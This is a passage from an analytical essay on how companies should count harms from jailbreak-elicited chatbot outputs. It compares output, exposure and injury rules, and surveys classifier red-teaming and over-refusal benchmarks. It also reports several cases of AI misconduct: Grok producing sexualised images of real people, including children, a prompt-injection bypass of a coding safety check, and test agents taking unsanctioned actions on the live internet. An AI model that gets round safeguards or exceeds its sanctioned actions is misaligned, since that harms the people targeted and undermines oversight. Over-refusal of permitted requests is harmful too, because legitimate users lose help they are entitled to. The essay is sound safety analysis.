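The shop might reasonably decide that the slur injured nobody and revealed nothing new about its chatbot. Some people would still object that a company that dismisses such outputs helps make them normal. They could mean that the public becomes more accepting of slurs, that the company's own standards slip, or that the user becomes a worse person. Each of these effects would depend on a different chain of events.

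| Norm | What would have to happen | Weak point for a private slur |
|---|---|---|
| The public's sense of what is acceptable | Many people meet such content, it upsets them less, and they accept it or assume that others do | Only one person meets it |
| The company's standards | Staff get used to harmless failures, stop treating them as failures, and overlook a serious one | The slur may have nothing in common with a serious failure |
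| The user's character | The user extracts such content often, stops minding it, and treats other people worse | One evening isn't a habit |

### The public's sense of what is acceptable

*Exposure to hate speech increases prejudice through desensitization* (Soral, Bilewicz and Winiewski, 2018) reported two surveys and an experiment from Poland. In the first survey, 1,007 adults rated how offensive they found six examples of verbal abuse, according to The Journalist's Resource. They also said how often they came across hate speech, and whether they would accept members of the targeted minorities as neighbours, co-workers or relatives. People who came across hate speech more often tended to find it less offensive, and those who found it less offensive tended to be more prejudiced. The second survey, which asked 682 teenagers about refugees, found a similar pattern.

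Surveys like these can't show which came first. Someone who already dislikes refugees may spend more time on websites where people insult them, and may find the insults less offensive for the same reason.

One experiment tested how exposure to hate speech affected 76 participants. International Business Times' *Exposure to hate speech could make you more prejudiced* reports that students read five pages from discussion forums after being told they would judge the design. Half of them saw pages containing hateful comments. Afterwards, these students were less sensitive to hate speech and more prejudiced against its targets than the others.

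An experiment with about 38 people in each group needs an effect of roughly 0.65 standard deviations to have an 80% chance of detecting it. An effect that large would make the average exposed student more prejudiced than about 74% of the unexposed ones. Five web pages would be unlikely to have a lasting effect of that size. Small studies that do find an effect also tend to overestimate it, so this result is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

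In *Exposure to hate speech deteriorates neurocognitive mechanisms*, about 15 minutes of exposure reduced activity in a brain region that people use to think about other minds. The reduction appeared when participants considered somebody's pain, whether that person was Polish or Arab. This weaker brain response does not show that participants would treat anyone badly.

It is unclear whether any of this applies to the shop, where the output had one willing reader. The systematic review *Exposure to hate in online and traditional media* covers 55 studies, 22 of them randomised experiments. Their participants encountered hateful content online, in traditional media or in political propaganda. In all these settings people address an audience, which is quite different from getting a machine to produce a word.

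The difference matters if norms depend on what people think others accept. *Media of Contempt* (Soral, Liu and Bilewicz, 2020) surveyed 1,060 Polish adults about where they got their news, and questioned 628 of them again six months later. Frequent users of social media were more prejudiced against Muslims than people who relied on traditional media, and thought anti-Muslim hate speech was more normal. The paper suggests that social media use leads to prejudice partly by making hate speech seem normal. A private output is unlikely to have the same effect, because it gives the user no evidence of what other people accept. The shop's chatbot refused 20 times before it wrote the slur, and those refusals, if anything, suggest that the word is unacceptable.

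However, the 2018 studies attributed the effect to reduced sensitivity to hate speech rather than to social norms, and that could happen to someone reading alone. A user who gets a chatbot to write racist abuse for an hour every night might be affected much as a forum reader would. If a million people did this, the privacy of each conversation would do little to reduce the concern. But a single slur adds almost nothing to what the same user probably sees on social media.

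The deployer's own reviewers and testers may have the most exposure, since they read such content all day. Even for them, the forum experiment is an imperfect guide. *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation* asked people to judge hateful posts as a moderator would, and predicted that this would make them less tolerant of hate speech, not more. It also warned that judging hateful content may affect people differently from being its target.

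### The company's own standards

The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the phrase "normalisation of deviance" for what happens when an organisation keeps breaking its own safety rules and nothing goes wrong. Staff gradually stop seeing the breaches as breaches and come to treat them as normal practice.

Vaughan's main example was the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The immediate cause was a failed O-ring, a rubber seal in one of the booster rockets. Engineers had found damaged O-rings after earlier flights, but those flights had returned safely. The presidential commission called the disaster "an accident rooted in history". According to *What will be AI's Challenger disaster* (2025), NASA had ignored engineers' warnings, pressed ahead despite known risks and relied on overly optimistic safety assessments.

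The 24 successful flights before Challenger were weaker evidence of safety than they must have seemed. If every flight had a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, 24 in a row would still succeed about 38% of the time.

Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, endorsed an essay by the security researcher Johann Rehberger that applies Vaughan's idea to AI. Willison worried that nobody would take prompt injection seriously until it caused a headline-grabbing loss. Companies were giving AI agents access to private data despite a known weakness, and each month without a disaster made this seem more reasonable. Willison also predicted "a challenger disaster for coding agents security" in 2026.

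Events in August 2026 show why a clean record can mislead. Anthropic had made an automatic safety check the default in its coding tool and published tests in which all 720 prompt injection attempts failed. Willison wanted more independent confirmation and hoped the prediction would turn out wrong. Later that month, Rehberger found an attack on the same check that worked about 80% of the time. It hid malicious code in a downloaded archive instead of giving the model instructions, so it wasn't a classic prompt injection. The 720 failures were good evidence about the attacks the testers had tried, but not about this one.

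All this concerns prompt injection, which usually has a victim. In the Challenger example, damage to the earlier O-rings was a warning because a complete failure of the same part could kill the crew. To apply that example to the shop's slur, one would have to show that the safeguard that let the slur through is also what stops the chatbot from helping a poisoner, but some companies use separate filters for subjects like poisoning.

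Attitudes might spread even where the software is separate. A team that has closed 500 reports of rude language as "just a jailbreak" may close the next one as quickly, even if it contains a workable recipe for something dangerous. I think this is the most plausible way for tolerance to do damage, because it requires only tired people and a form that puts all jailbreaks in one category. The remedy is to have someone look at the content before closing a report.

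### Whether a harmless act can be wrong

The claim about the user's character predates computers. In *Harmless Wrongdoing* (1988), the American philosopher Joel Feinberg asked whether the state may punish acts that are immoral but harm nobody. He counted something as a harm only if it both set back a person's interests and wronged that person, so an adult who freely agreed to something was not harmed by it in this sense. He allowed that some victimless acts might be evil, but he thought this was hardly ever a good enough reason to make them crimes.

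Feinberg was writing about criminal law, and a shop that bans slurs from its chatbot isn't imposing criminal punishment. But his distinction between wronging somebody and doing something wrong is useful for harm accounting. Even if the user behaved badly, there may be no injury to record.

Philosophers of video games have argued about a harder version of this problem since 2009, when Morgan Luck described the gamer's dilemma. As *A new solution to the gamer's dilemma* (2015) sets it out, most gamers regularly commit virtual murder and think it permissible because the only victims are computer-controlled characters. The same reasoning would permit virtual child abuse, which also involves no real child, but gamers think that is wrong. They must therefore accept virtual child abuse, reject virtual murder, or find a relevant difference between the two.

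Christopher Bartel, as summarised in IEET's *The Gamer's Dilemma*, replies that virtual child abuse is child pornography, while virtual murder doesn't belong to any comparable category. On this view the image itself is objectionable, whatever happens to the characters. This explains well why the two seem morally different, but it doesn't explain why such an image is wrong when nobody was abused to make it.

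*A new solution to the gamer's dilemma* rejects the assumption that all virtual murders are alike and argues that the context in which a game presents an act makes the difference. *How to (dis)solve the Gamer's Dilemma* (2020) focuses on how real the experience feels to the player. On this view, a crude cartoon murder is acceptable, but a simulation that feels like killing someone may not be. *Is It Distinctively Wrong to Simulate Doing Wrong?* accepts the conclusion most gamers want to avoid, that virtual murder is wrong too, even if the game does no damage to the player's moral character. *Resisting the Gamer's Dilemma* doubts the intuitions themselves, since people might mistake disgust at one act for a moral judgement.

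Most of these replies give little reason to fault the shop's user. Seeing a word on a screen isn't a realistic experience of hurting anyone. The user was in a contest with a machine, which is closer to making a parrot swear than to insulting a person. Only the view that simulating a wrong is itself wrong clearly counts against the user, and its defenders would still have to explain what wrong the user was simulating, since the slur wasn't aimed at anyone.

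It is harder to defend a user who spends every night making a chatbot play a frightened member of some minority in order to abuse it. The realism is part of the attraction here, and repetition might change how the user treats real people, though that claim needs evidence that the habit carries over.

Bartel's reply is strongest when the output is an image. If the image shows a real person, the act has a victim, so the question of whether a harmless act can be wrong does not arise.

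### The Grok image-editing episode

In late 2025, X added Grok's image editor to its social network. A user could reply to someone's photo and ask Grok to change it, and Grok would post the altered picture publicly. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Elon Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini and another of a rocket with a woman's undressed body on top. Over the nine days to 8 January, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days.

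Users asked Grok to remove people's clothes, put them in bikinis and place them in sexual poses. Some of the women were actresses, musicians or influencers, but others appeared to be ordinary X users. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* reports that in an earlier sample of posts, the research group AI Forensics found that 81% of the people in "minimal attire" appeared to be women. The group also identified more than 350 public figures. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that somebody turned a child's "before-school selfie" into a picture of her in a bikini.

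The New York Times conservatively estimated that Grok posted 1.8 million sexualised images of women, after using AI models to examine 525,000 images and checking a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that about 65% of a random sample of 20,000 images were sexualised, which implies roughly three million in total. Its sample included 101 sexualised images of children, which implies about 23,000 across all of Grok's posts. Allowing for sampling error alone, the real number would be somewhere between 19,000 and 28,000.

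For the larger total, the Center counted any picture of a person in underwear or swimwear, so Musk's own bikini picture would qualify. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an AI-generated summary, describes all three million as non-consensual, but that can't be determined from the Center's count. Even if only one in ten lacked consent, there would still be 300,000 non-consensual images.

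X was slow to remove the images. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still accessible on X, and images could remain available at their direct URLs after X had removed the posts.

X restricted the feature to paying users on 8 January, which greatly reduced the number of images. It then said it would stop Grok's public account from making pictures of real people in revealing clothing. According to Crowell & Moring's *UK regulators move to curb AI nudification tools*, that ban applied only where such images are illegal. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece bathing suits. In early February, Reuters found that Grok would still sexualise pictures of people even when the user warned that those people had not consented, according to Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies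 Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026).

Governments reacted quickly at first. Indonesia and Malaysia were the first to block Grok. Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January, and the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced an EU investigation two weeks later. Neither regulator has reached a decision. In October, Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) narrowed the British investigation to X's duties on illegal content.

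On 23 November, Virginia and Oregon filed the first lawsuits by US states over Grok's sexual deepfakes, accusing SpaceX of misleading people about Grok's safeguards (Stanciuc, 2026, *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes*). On 2 December, an EU ban on AI systems that generate such images took effect, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover (European Commission, *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*). The ban covers systems built to generate these images and those sold without reasonable safety measures (Law Society of Ireland, 2026, *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps*).

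Grok's maker, formerly xAI and now SpaceX Super Intelligence, puts much of the blame on users. In July it sued a man it accused of using Grok to make sexual images of children. After the two states sued, X's safety team replied that users had deliberately got around its safeguards (Popular AI, 2026, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*). This may be true of some users, but it is hard to believe of most, because a request to put someone in a bikini does little to hide what the user wants.

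Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, is suing the company over images, including a video of her "being chloroformed and prepared for a sexual assault". The company argues in its defence that it removed the images that broke its rules, that sensible people would recognise the rest as fictitious, and that it "did not determine the content of the relevant users' prompts". Asato answers that the company rewrote users' requests to add its own graphic details and published the results from an account it controls.

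### What Grok shows about private outputs

Grok's images harmed the people in them directly, so they don't prove that tolerating bad outputs corrupts everyone. A schoolgirl was wronged when a stranger undressed her picture in public, whether or not this weakened wider norms. Most of the images took little or no skill to extract, and Grok posted them where anyone could see them. They showed real people, many of whom could be identified.

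The episode offers some evidence about the public's norms. The surge followed Musk's posts, and users could see thousands of others making the same requests and the platform's owner joining in, which is how one would expect a norm to weaken. The timing doesn't prove that one did, because the tool was new and people also learned about it from the publicity. The number of images fell sharply once X charged for the feature, so ease of access also mattered. In either case, the effect depended on people seeing each other's requests, which users of the shop's chatbot can't do.

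Users could still generate sexual images privately in Grok's app and on its website after X restricted the public account. Those images are closer to the hard case, but the published counts don't include them. Unlike the slur, the images may wrong the person shown.

In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok. One report called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread as a low risk. Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025, and the chatbot had already failed very publicly that July, when it praised Hitler. This could be normalisation of deviance, in which standards slip as staff get used to small failures. Vergnolle's own explanation is that the company removed its guardrails or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess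 and market value. If so, the company chose low standards rather than gradually drifting into them.

### The case against calling everything harm

Recording every provoked sentence as a harm could also weaken norms, because the word "harm" may stop meaning much to a company's staff. Suppose the shop's record lists three injured customers and 3,000 provoked slurs. A manager who reads a random tenth of the entries has about a 73% chance of missing all three customers.

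Some evidence suggests that people do stop paying attention. In a study Anthropic published in August 2026, 1,053 paid developers approved or refused requests from a coding assistant, one of which the researchers had replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the developers refused it. Willison attributed this to fatigue, which is plausible, but the study had no comparison group that saw fewer requests, and some of the developers may not have recognised the danger.

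Overcounting could also discourage good-faith testing. A researcher who reports a fault doesn't want to appear in the company's records as the cause of 40 harms, and a company that reports its total to investors can lower it by testing less. The public would lose out, because such reports get faults fixed. When researchers showed in 2026 that they could recover the hidden reasoning of several companies' models, the companies acknowledged the report and the attack stopped working. The same year, Anthropic fixed a flaw that had let a tester get Claude to leak a user's name, city and employer.

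However, good intentions don't make a test harmless. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute found that agents in its own security tests had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet in 19 instances, some of which targeted real people. The attempts failed, and the Institute knew of no resulting harm. But if one had succeeded, the victim's loss would have belonged in the record of injuries like anyone else's. A slur elicited by an ordinary tester should stay out of that record because it hurt nobody, regardless of the tester's intentions.

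The remaining worry is that provocateurs will decide what the company works on. Fifty bored people who each extract 60 slurs can produce all 3,000 of the shop's entries. If engineers divide their time in proportion to the number of entries, the three injured customers will get 0.1% of it. The provocateurs will probably enjoy the attention. The engineers may also make the chatbot over-refuse, rejecting legitimate questions that merely look offensive.

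This is a good argument against ranking problems by how many outputs people can provoke. It becomes dangerous when a company uses it to decide which users count as provoking them. X's safety team described the people who made Grok's images as users who got around safeguards. A company could use that description to dismiss millions of images as the work of troublemakers, even though the women in the pictures had no part in provoking them.

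## Three counting rules and what each costs

A deployer needs a rule for which harmful outputs to record as deployment harms. Without one, it could record so many attacker-elicited slurs that injuries to customers are hard to find, or leave out real victims because an attacker elicited the output. There are three obvious candidates.

Under the output rule, a company counts every forbidden output. Under the exposure rule, it counts an output only if someone other than the adversary is exposed to it. Under the injury rule, it counts the injuries that occurred and the added injury it expects, which it estimates with the earlier uplift formula. It records business costs and evidence about the system separately from these injuries.

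### One month under each rule

Suppose a company with a popular general-purpose chatbot learns of 10,000 elicited harmful outputs in one month. These are 9,600 insults, 390 sets of easily found instructions, nine rare technical answers and one self-harm conversation, in which a user in crisis got past the safeguards. The numbers are invented.

Users kept 9,550 of the insults to themselves and posted 30 as screenshots. One user sent the other 20 to a colleague, who was badly upset. The sender wouldn't have bothered to write so many by hand, so the company attributes the colleague's distress partly to its chatbot. Only the users saw the other outputs.

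The injury rule also requires estimates. The company guesses that three of the people who got the easily found instructions mean to hurt somebody. The instructions raise each one's chance of success by 0.001, and a successful attack injures two people, so the expected added injury is 3 × 0.001 × 2 = 0.006. The nine rare answers went to three people, each with a 1% chance of planning an attack. The answers would raise an attacker's chance of success by 0.01, and a successful attack would injure 10,000 people, so the expected added injury is 3 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 3. The company also estimates a 5% chance that the self-harm conversation led to a serious injury that would not otherwise have happened.

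| Elicited outputs | Output rule | Exposure rule | Injury rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insults kept private | 9,550 | 0 | 0 |
| Insults posted as screenshots | 30 | 30 | 0, with £3,000 of staff time under business costs |
| Insults sent to one colleague | 20 | 20 | 1 person distressed |
| Easily found instructions | 390 | 0 | 0.006 expected serious injuries |
| Rare technical answers | 9 | 0 | 3 expected serious injuries, with one entry under evidence |
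| Self-harm conversation | 1 | 0 | 0.05 expected serious injuries |
| **Total** | **10,000** | **50** | **1 person distressed and about 3.06 expected serious injuries** |

The rare answers make up 0.09% of the total under the output rule but about 98% of the expected serious injuries. If the company prevented half the insults, it could report a 48% improvement without making anyone noticeably safer. The output rule also leaves out harm done with permitted outputs, such as the fake dating profiles that Anthropic found.

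The exposure rule leaves out all of the rare answers and the self-harm conversation, because the only person exposed was the user. It might even leave out a murder, since someone who dies of poison was exposed to the poison but probably never saw the recipe.

Both the output rule and the exposure rule count the upset colleague 20 times. The output rule also counts one fault nine times if the same trick produced all the rare answers, and it lets a user who keeps regenerating a response add 50 entries in a few minutes.

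The company can also double-count under the injury rule. If one of the three people carries out an attack the following year, the company must replace its estimate for that person with the actual victims. If it already has a yearly estimate for the fault, it should use the nine answers to revise that estimate, not to add a second one. It also shouldn't add the colleague's distress to the 3.06, because being insulted is a less serious injury than being maimed.

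### What each rule rewards

Companies and researchers usually apply the output rule as an attack success rate. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), every violating response counts equally towards this rate. Suppose testers make 1,000 attempts, 950 to get insults and 50 to get weapons instructions. One chatbot writes 100 insults and gives no instructions, for a rate of 10%. Another writes 10 insults and gives instructions 40 times, for a rate of 5%, so it looks twice as safe. The benchmark also reports how often a system gives violating responses when nobody is attacking it. That figure is useful, but it doesn't account for severity either.

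*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) objects that the rate combines measures that researchers could report separately: how far the model complied, how severe the content was, how hard it was to obtain and how much the result depends on the test's settings. It suggests plotting successes against the number of repeated requests, which would distinguish a system that withstands repeated requests from one that only has a low risk per attempt. It also warns against combining the separate measures into a single score.

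The easiest way to lower a chatbot's attack success rate is to make it refuse more requests. Refusing everything would bring the rate to zero but make the chatbot useless. A company can also lower its count by forbidding less. If it dropped its rule against insults, 9,600 of the month's 10,000 entries would no longer count.

The exposure rule takes little work to apply, and it gives a company a good reason to be careful with chatbots that post in public, as Grok did. But it gives no reason to spend money on keeping dangerous instructions from a person who reads them alone. The injury rule directs money to the rare answers and the self-harm conversation, where most of the danger is. But a company can also improve its record under it by making more optimistic guesses or by not looking for victims.

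### Whether refusing more makes a model safer

Evidence conflicts on how closely refusals and safety go together. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models and found almost no correlation between how often a model refused harmless requests and how often it complied with harmful ones (r = −0.032). Airavata, an Indian model, refused 40.7% of the harmless requests in one test and still complied with 11.7% of the harmful ones. Qwen-2.5-7B, a small Chinese model, refused only 0.8% of the harmless requests and complied with 0.16% of the harmful ones. However, a sample of 21 models is too small to rule out a moderate correlation in either direction.

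*SSP-Bench* (2026) found nearly the opposite. In its tests, models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones that looked suspicious, with a rank correlation of 0.836. Models in the Qwen 3.5 family scored 98 to 99% for safety but answered only 78 to 84% of the harmless questions.

The two studies used different models and questions, which may explain the difference. Both compare one model with another, so their results don't directly apply to a company with a single filter, which has to choose how suspicious a conversation must look before the filter blocks it. If the company lowers that threshold, it will block more attacks and more innocent people. A better filter can reduce both errors, but building one takes longer than moving a threshold, so a manager with a target for attack success may lower the threshold instead.

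Insults are the most common harm in the invented month, so a company using the output rule would probably tackle them first. The resulting refusals may hurt the people the rule against slurs is supposed to protect. In *SSP-Bench*, harmless questions about hate and discrimination drew the most refusals of any category, at 16.3%. Al Hasan and Biswas describe a user who wrote about being proud to be Jewish. Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, replied that it could not provide a response that people might find discriminatory.

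### The price of Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on the downsides of blocking jailbreaks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that check both what users write to Claude and what Claude writes back. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and had language models generate training examples from it. The permitted content matters as much as the forbidden content because it teaches the filter to allow harmless requests, such as a question about school chemistry.

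About 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get an early version to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for rewards of up to $15,000. Nobody found a method that worked on all ten. But the early version would also have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website, so no company could have sold it. A target for attack success pushes developers toward an extreme like this one.

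A later version, aimed at chemical weapons, cut the success rate of automated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it led to about 19 more refusals, an increase of 0.38 percentage points. It also increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) presents a successor that needs less computation. A probe, a very simple calculation on the numbers inside the model as it writes, checks every exchange. If the probe marks an exchange as suspicious, a larger classifier examines all of it, including the user's side. Over a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. In about 1,700 hours of attacks, testers found one serious weakness and no method that worked on all eight target questions.

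| | 2025 classifiers | 2026 successor |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals on real traffic | 0.38 percentage points more than without them | 0.05% of queries |
| Added computing cost | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Estimated hours of human attacks | Over 3,000, on the early version that refused 44% | About 1,700 |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an 87% drop in refusals, which is correct relative to the older system's published rate of 0.38%. But Cunningham and colleagues also measured their own implementation of the older design, which refused only 0.073% of traffic, and the drop from that rate is about a third. Both comparisons are rough because the two older systems had different settings and covered different weapons. The saving in computing is much clearer.

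The 0.05% is also an upper limit on the share of innocent queries the filter would refuse, because some of the refused queries were presumably real attempts to get weapons information. On 10 million queries, the limit would be 5,000 wrongful refusals. That is a small harm to accept for protection against mass casualties, but it would be strange to accept it for protection against insults that users ask for.

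### Who gets refused

An average over all traffic doesn't show which users false alarms affect most. Most people never ask a chatbot about viruses, but a virologist may ask mostly about them. Sharma and colleagues noticed that their filters' false alarms were more common in conversations about chemistry.

*RefusalBench* (2026), an over-refusal benchmark for biology, suggests that over-refusal rates can differ widely between models. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of the prompts that the benchmark classes as benign, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 41.7%. There were only 12 benign prompts, each tried five times, so a single prompt can move the result by about eight percentage points. Framing can also change the rate. Amazon's Nova Pro refused 0.6% of the full set of prompts in their original form and 86.7% under one alternative framing. Anthropic has since released newer models, but older over-refusal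 tests would be of little help in judging them. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the classic tests are close to saturated, meaning that current models score too similarly to be told apart.

Anthropic made this trade-off openly when it launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Blocked questions went to a weaker model, so users still got answers, but worse ones. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an August update reduced these diversions by about 85%, mainly by letting through everyday questions such as what a lab result means. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model.

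The injury rule doesn't always favour fewer refusals. Anthropic believed that Fable 5 could give a would-be bioweapon maker capabilities available nowhere else. If so, even a small chance of misuse can outweigh a great deal of inconvenience. But refusals can also injure people, for example when a blocked answer about symptoms leads someone to see a doctor too late. A company that estimates the injuries its filters prevent should also estimate the ones they cause.

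### Judging the answer as well as the request

A model can give a partial answer instead of answering fully or refusing. In August 2025, OpenAI described safe-completions, a training method it had used for GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain that earlier training taught models to decide whether to comply or refuse based mainly on the request, which made them easy to fool. OpenAI's o3 refused a bluntly worded question about igniting a firework compound from a distance, but answered in full when the same question was worded like an engineering exercise.

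Safe-completion training scores the answer instead. Each answer gets a safety score, s, and a helpfulness score, h, both between 0 and 1, and the model's reward is

r = h × s

The safety score falls further for a severe violation than for a borderline one. Suppose, with invented scores, that a complete set of dangerous instructions has h = 1 and s = 0, so its reward is 0. A bare refusal with h = 0.1 and s = 1 gets 0.1. A safe answer that explains the general principle and points to the official safety standards, with h = 0.6 and s = 1, gets 0.6, so training teaches the model to give that answer. Intent still matters under OpenAI's policy, which is to refuse even general information to someone who announces a plan to blow up a building.

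Yuan and colleagues compared GPT-5 with o3 on about 9,000 prompts from real ChatGPT use. GPT-5's rate of safe answers was 9 percentage points higher on requests that could be innocent or harmful and 10 points higher on plainly malicious ones. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, rated 90% of GPT-5's answers and 85% of o3's as safe. They found GPT-5's answer more helpful 56% of the time and o3's 32%.

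On prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. If each model had given 100 unsafe answers, the output rule would record 100 for both, while the injury rule would reflect that about 15 of GPT-5's answers and 43 of o3's carried that level of risk.

GPT-5 and o3 differ in many ways besides this training, so the whole improvement can't be attributed to the method. A comparison in which only the safety training differed found smaller gains in safety and a similar gain in helpfulness. The prompts also came from ordinary use, so these results don't show how well the method works against an adversary who keeps trying for 12 hours.

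### Estimates that a company can shade

The injury rule's main weakness is that it depends on guesses. In the invented month, the company estimated a 1% chance that each recipient of a rare answer was planning an attack. An estimate of 0.1% would have lowered the month's expected serious injuries from about 3.06 to 0.36, and nobody could have shown that estimate to be wrong. Anthropic, which can read its users' conversations, could not tell whether some of the biologists it blocked in 2026 were doing legitimate research, as Slashdot's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Possible Efforts to Build Biological Weapons* (2026) reports.

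People can disagree widely in good faith about even a single jailbreak. Anthropic considered the June 2026 jailbreak of Fable 5 minor, but according to CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), US officials received reports that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had apparently extracted information useful for cyberattacks.

Some of the disagreement comes from self-interest. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave complains that AI companies dispute the severity of outsiders' reports and decide on their own when to update their safeguards. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many of these companies. Testers have an interest too, since a severe finding is better for their reputation than a trivial one, but they don't control the company's record.

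A company can also be wrong without misrepresenting anything. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that Anthropic downgraded its February risk verdict after discovering the lapse. The lapse went unnoticed for eleven months, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the company's 186-page document, though the revised risk was still no higher than "low". Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the correction, but in February an outsider could not have known that the estimate rested on a false assumption.

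Anthropic's draft scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks contains a partial remedy. Anthropic scores each jailbreak on how far it takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily an attacker could find it. Staff may raise the resulting level if they think the scores understate the danger, but they may not lower it. They could still bias the four scores, so it would help if someone outside the company checked a sample. It would also help to publish each estimate as a range, such as "0.3 to 30 expected injuries" rather than 3.06, to show how uncertain it is.

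### The privacy cost of looking

A company can't count private outputs without examining private conversations, and most of the people it examines will have done nothing wrong. Suppose users send the company 10 million queries in the month, and 10,000 of them produce elicited outputs. An automatic detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest:

- 10,000 × 0.9 = 9,000 elicited outputs
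- 9,990,000 × 0.005 = 49,950 innocent exchanges

About 85% of the flagged exchanges are innocent. Reading them all at three minutes each would take employees almost 3,000 hours, or about 18 people's full working time. The employees would read about illnesses, affairs and family quarrels that users had mentioned to nobody else.

Automatic screening intrudes less because it doesn't require an employee to read anything. In Cunningham and colleagues' system, the probe and the larger classifier are both software, and the probe sends the classifier about 5.5% of traffic, which would be 550,000 of the 10 million queries. Still, someone has to read a conversation to judge whether a technical answer was dangerous or a user was in crisis. Companies can also be forced to disclose stored conversations, as when a court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million of them.

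The output rule is the worst for privacy, because a complete count requires searching everyone's conversations for insults, which make up nearly all of the total but add almost no danger. The exposure rule requires much less searching, since complaints and public posts reveal many cases, although a company will rarely learn that a user forwarded something by email.

Under the injury rule, a company can limit human reading to a few dangerous subjects and signs of crisis. If a narrower detector wrongly flagged one exchange in 10,000, employees would read about 1,000 innocent exchanges in the month instead of about 50,000. Users should know in advance that employees may read some exchanges. One drawback is that some people in distress may say less if they know a stranger might read it, which is a reason to have the chatbot itself offer help before any employee gets involved.

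### What to write down

To apply the injury rule, a company needs five facts about each event that might matter. The examples in the table are invented.

| Fact | Rare technical answer | Self-harm conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Who was exposed | One user, as far as the company knows | The user alone |
| Effort | About 40 hours of skilled work | One false reason for asking |
| Availability elsewhere | Not found with a search engine or two rival chatbots | Easy to find online |
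| Possible victims | Anyone near the target of an attack | The user, who may be under 18 |
| Repeatability | 6 of 20 new sessions | 14 of 20 new sessions |

The company can use an attacker's effort, measured in hours or money, to estimate how many other people could get the same output. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* put the cost of finding a universal jailbreak at $58 for one model and probably more than $14,000 for the two strongest. But an injury should still count no matter how much effort the attacker needed.

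Whether harmful output was already available depends on when the model produced it. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw just before then would have given attackers something new. The same jailbreak today would score zero for capability gain, since every security scanner detects the flaw. Availability can't settle every case, though. As the self-harm conversation shows, a method anyone could look up may be more dangerous when it comes from something a lonely person has been confiding in for months.

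The company can estimate the number of private insults from a small random sample of conversations and report it on one line, so it doesn't need to fill in five facts for each of the 9,550.
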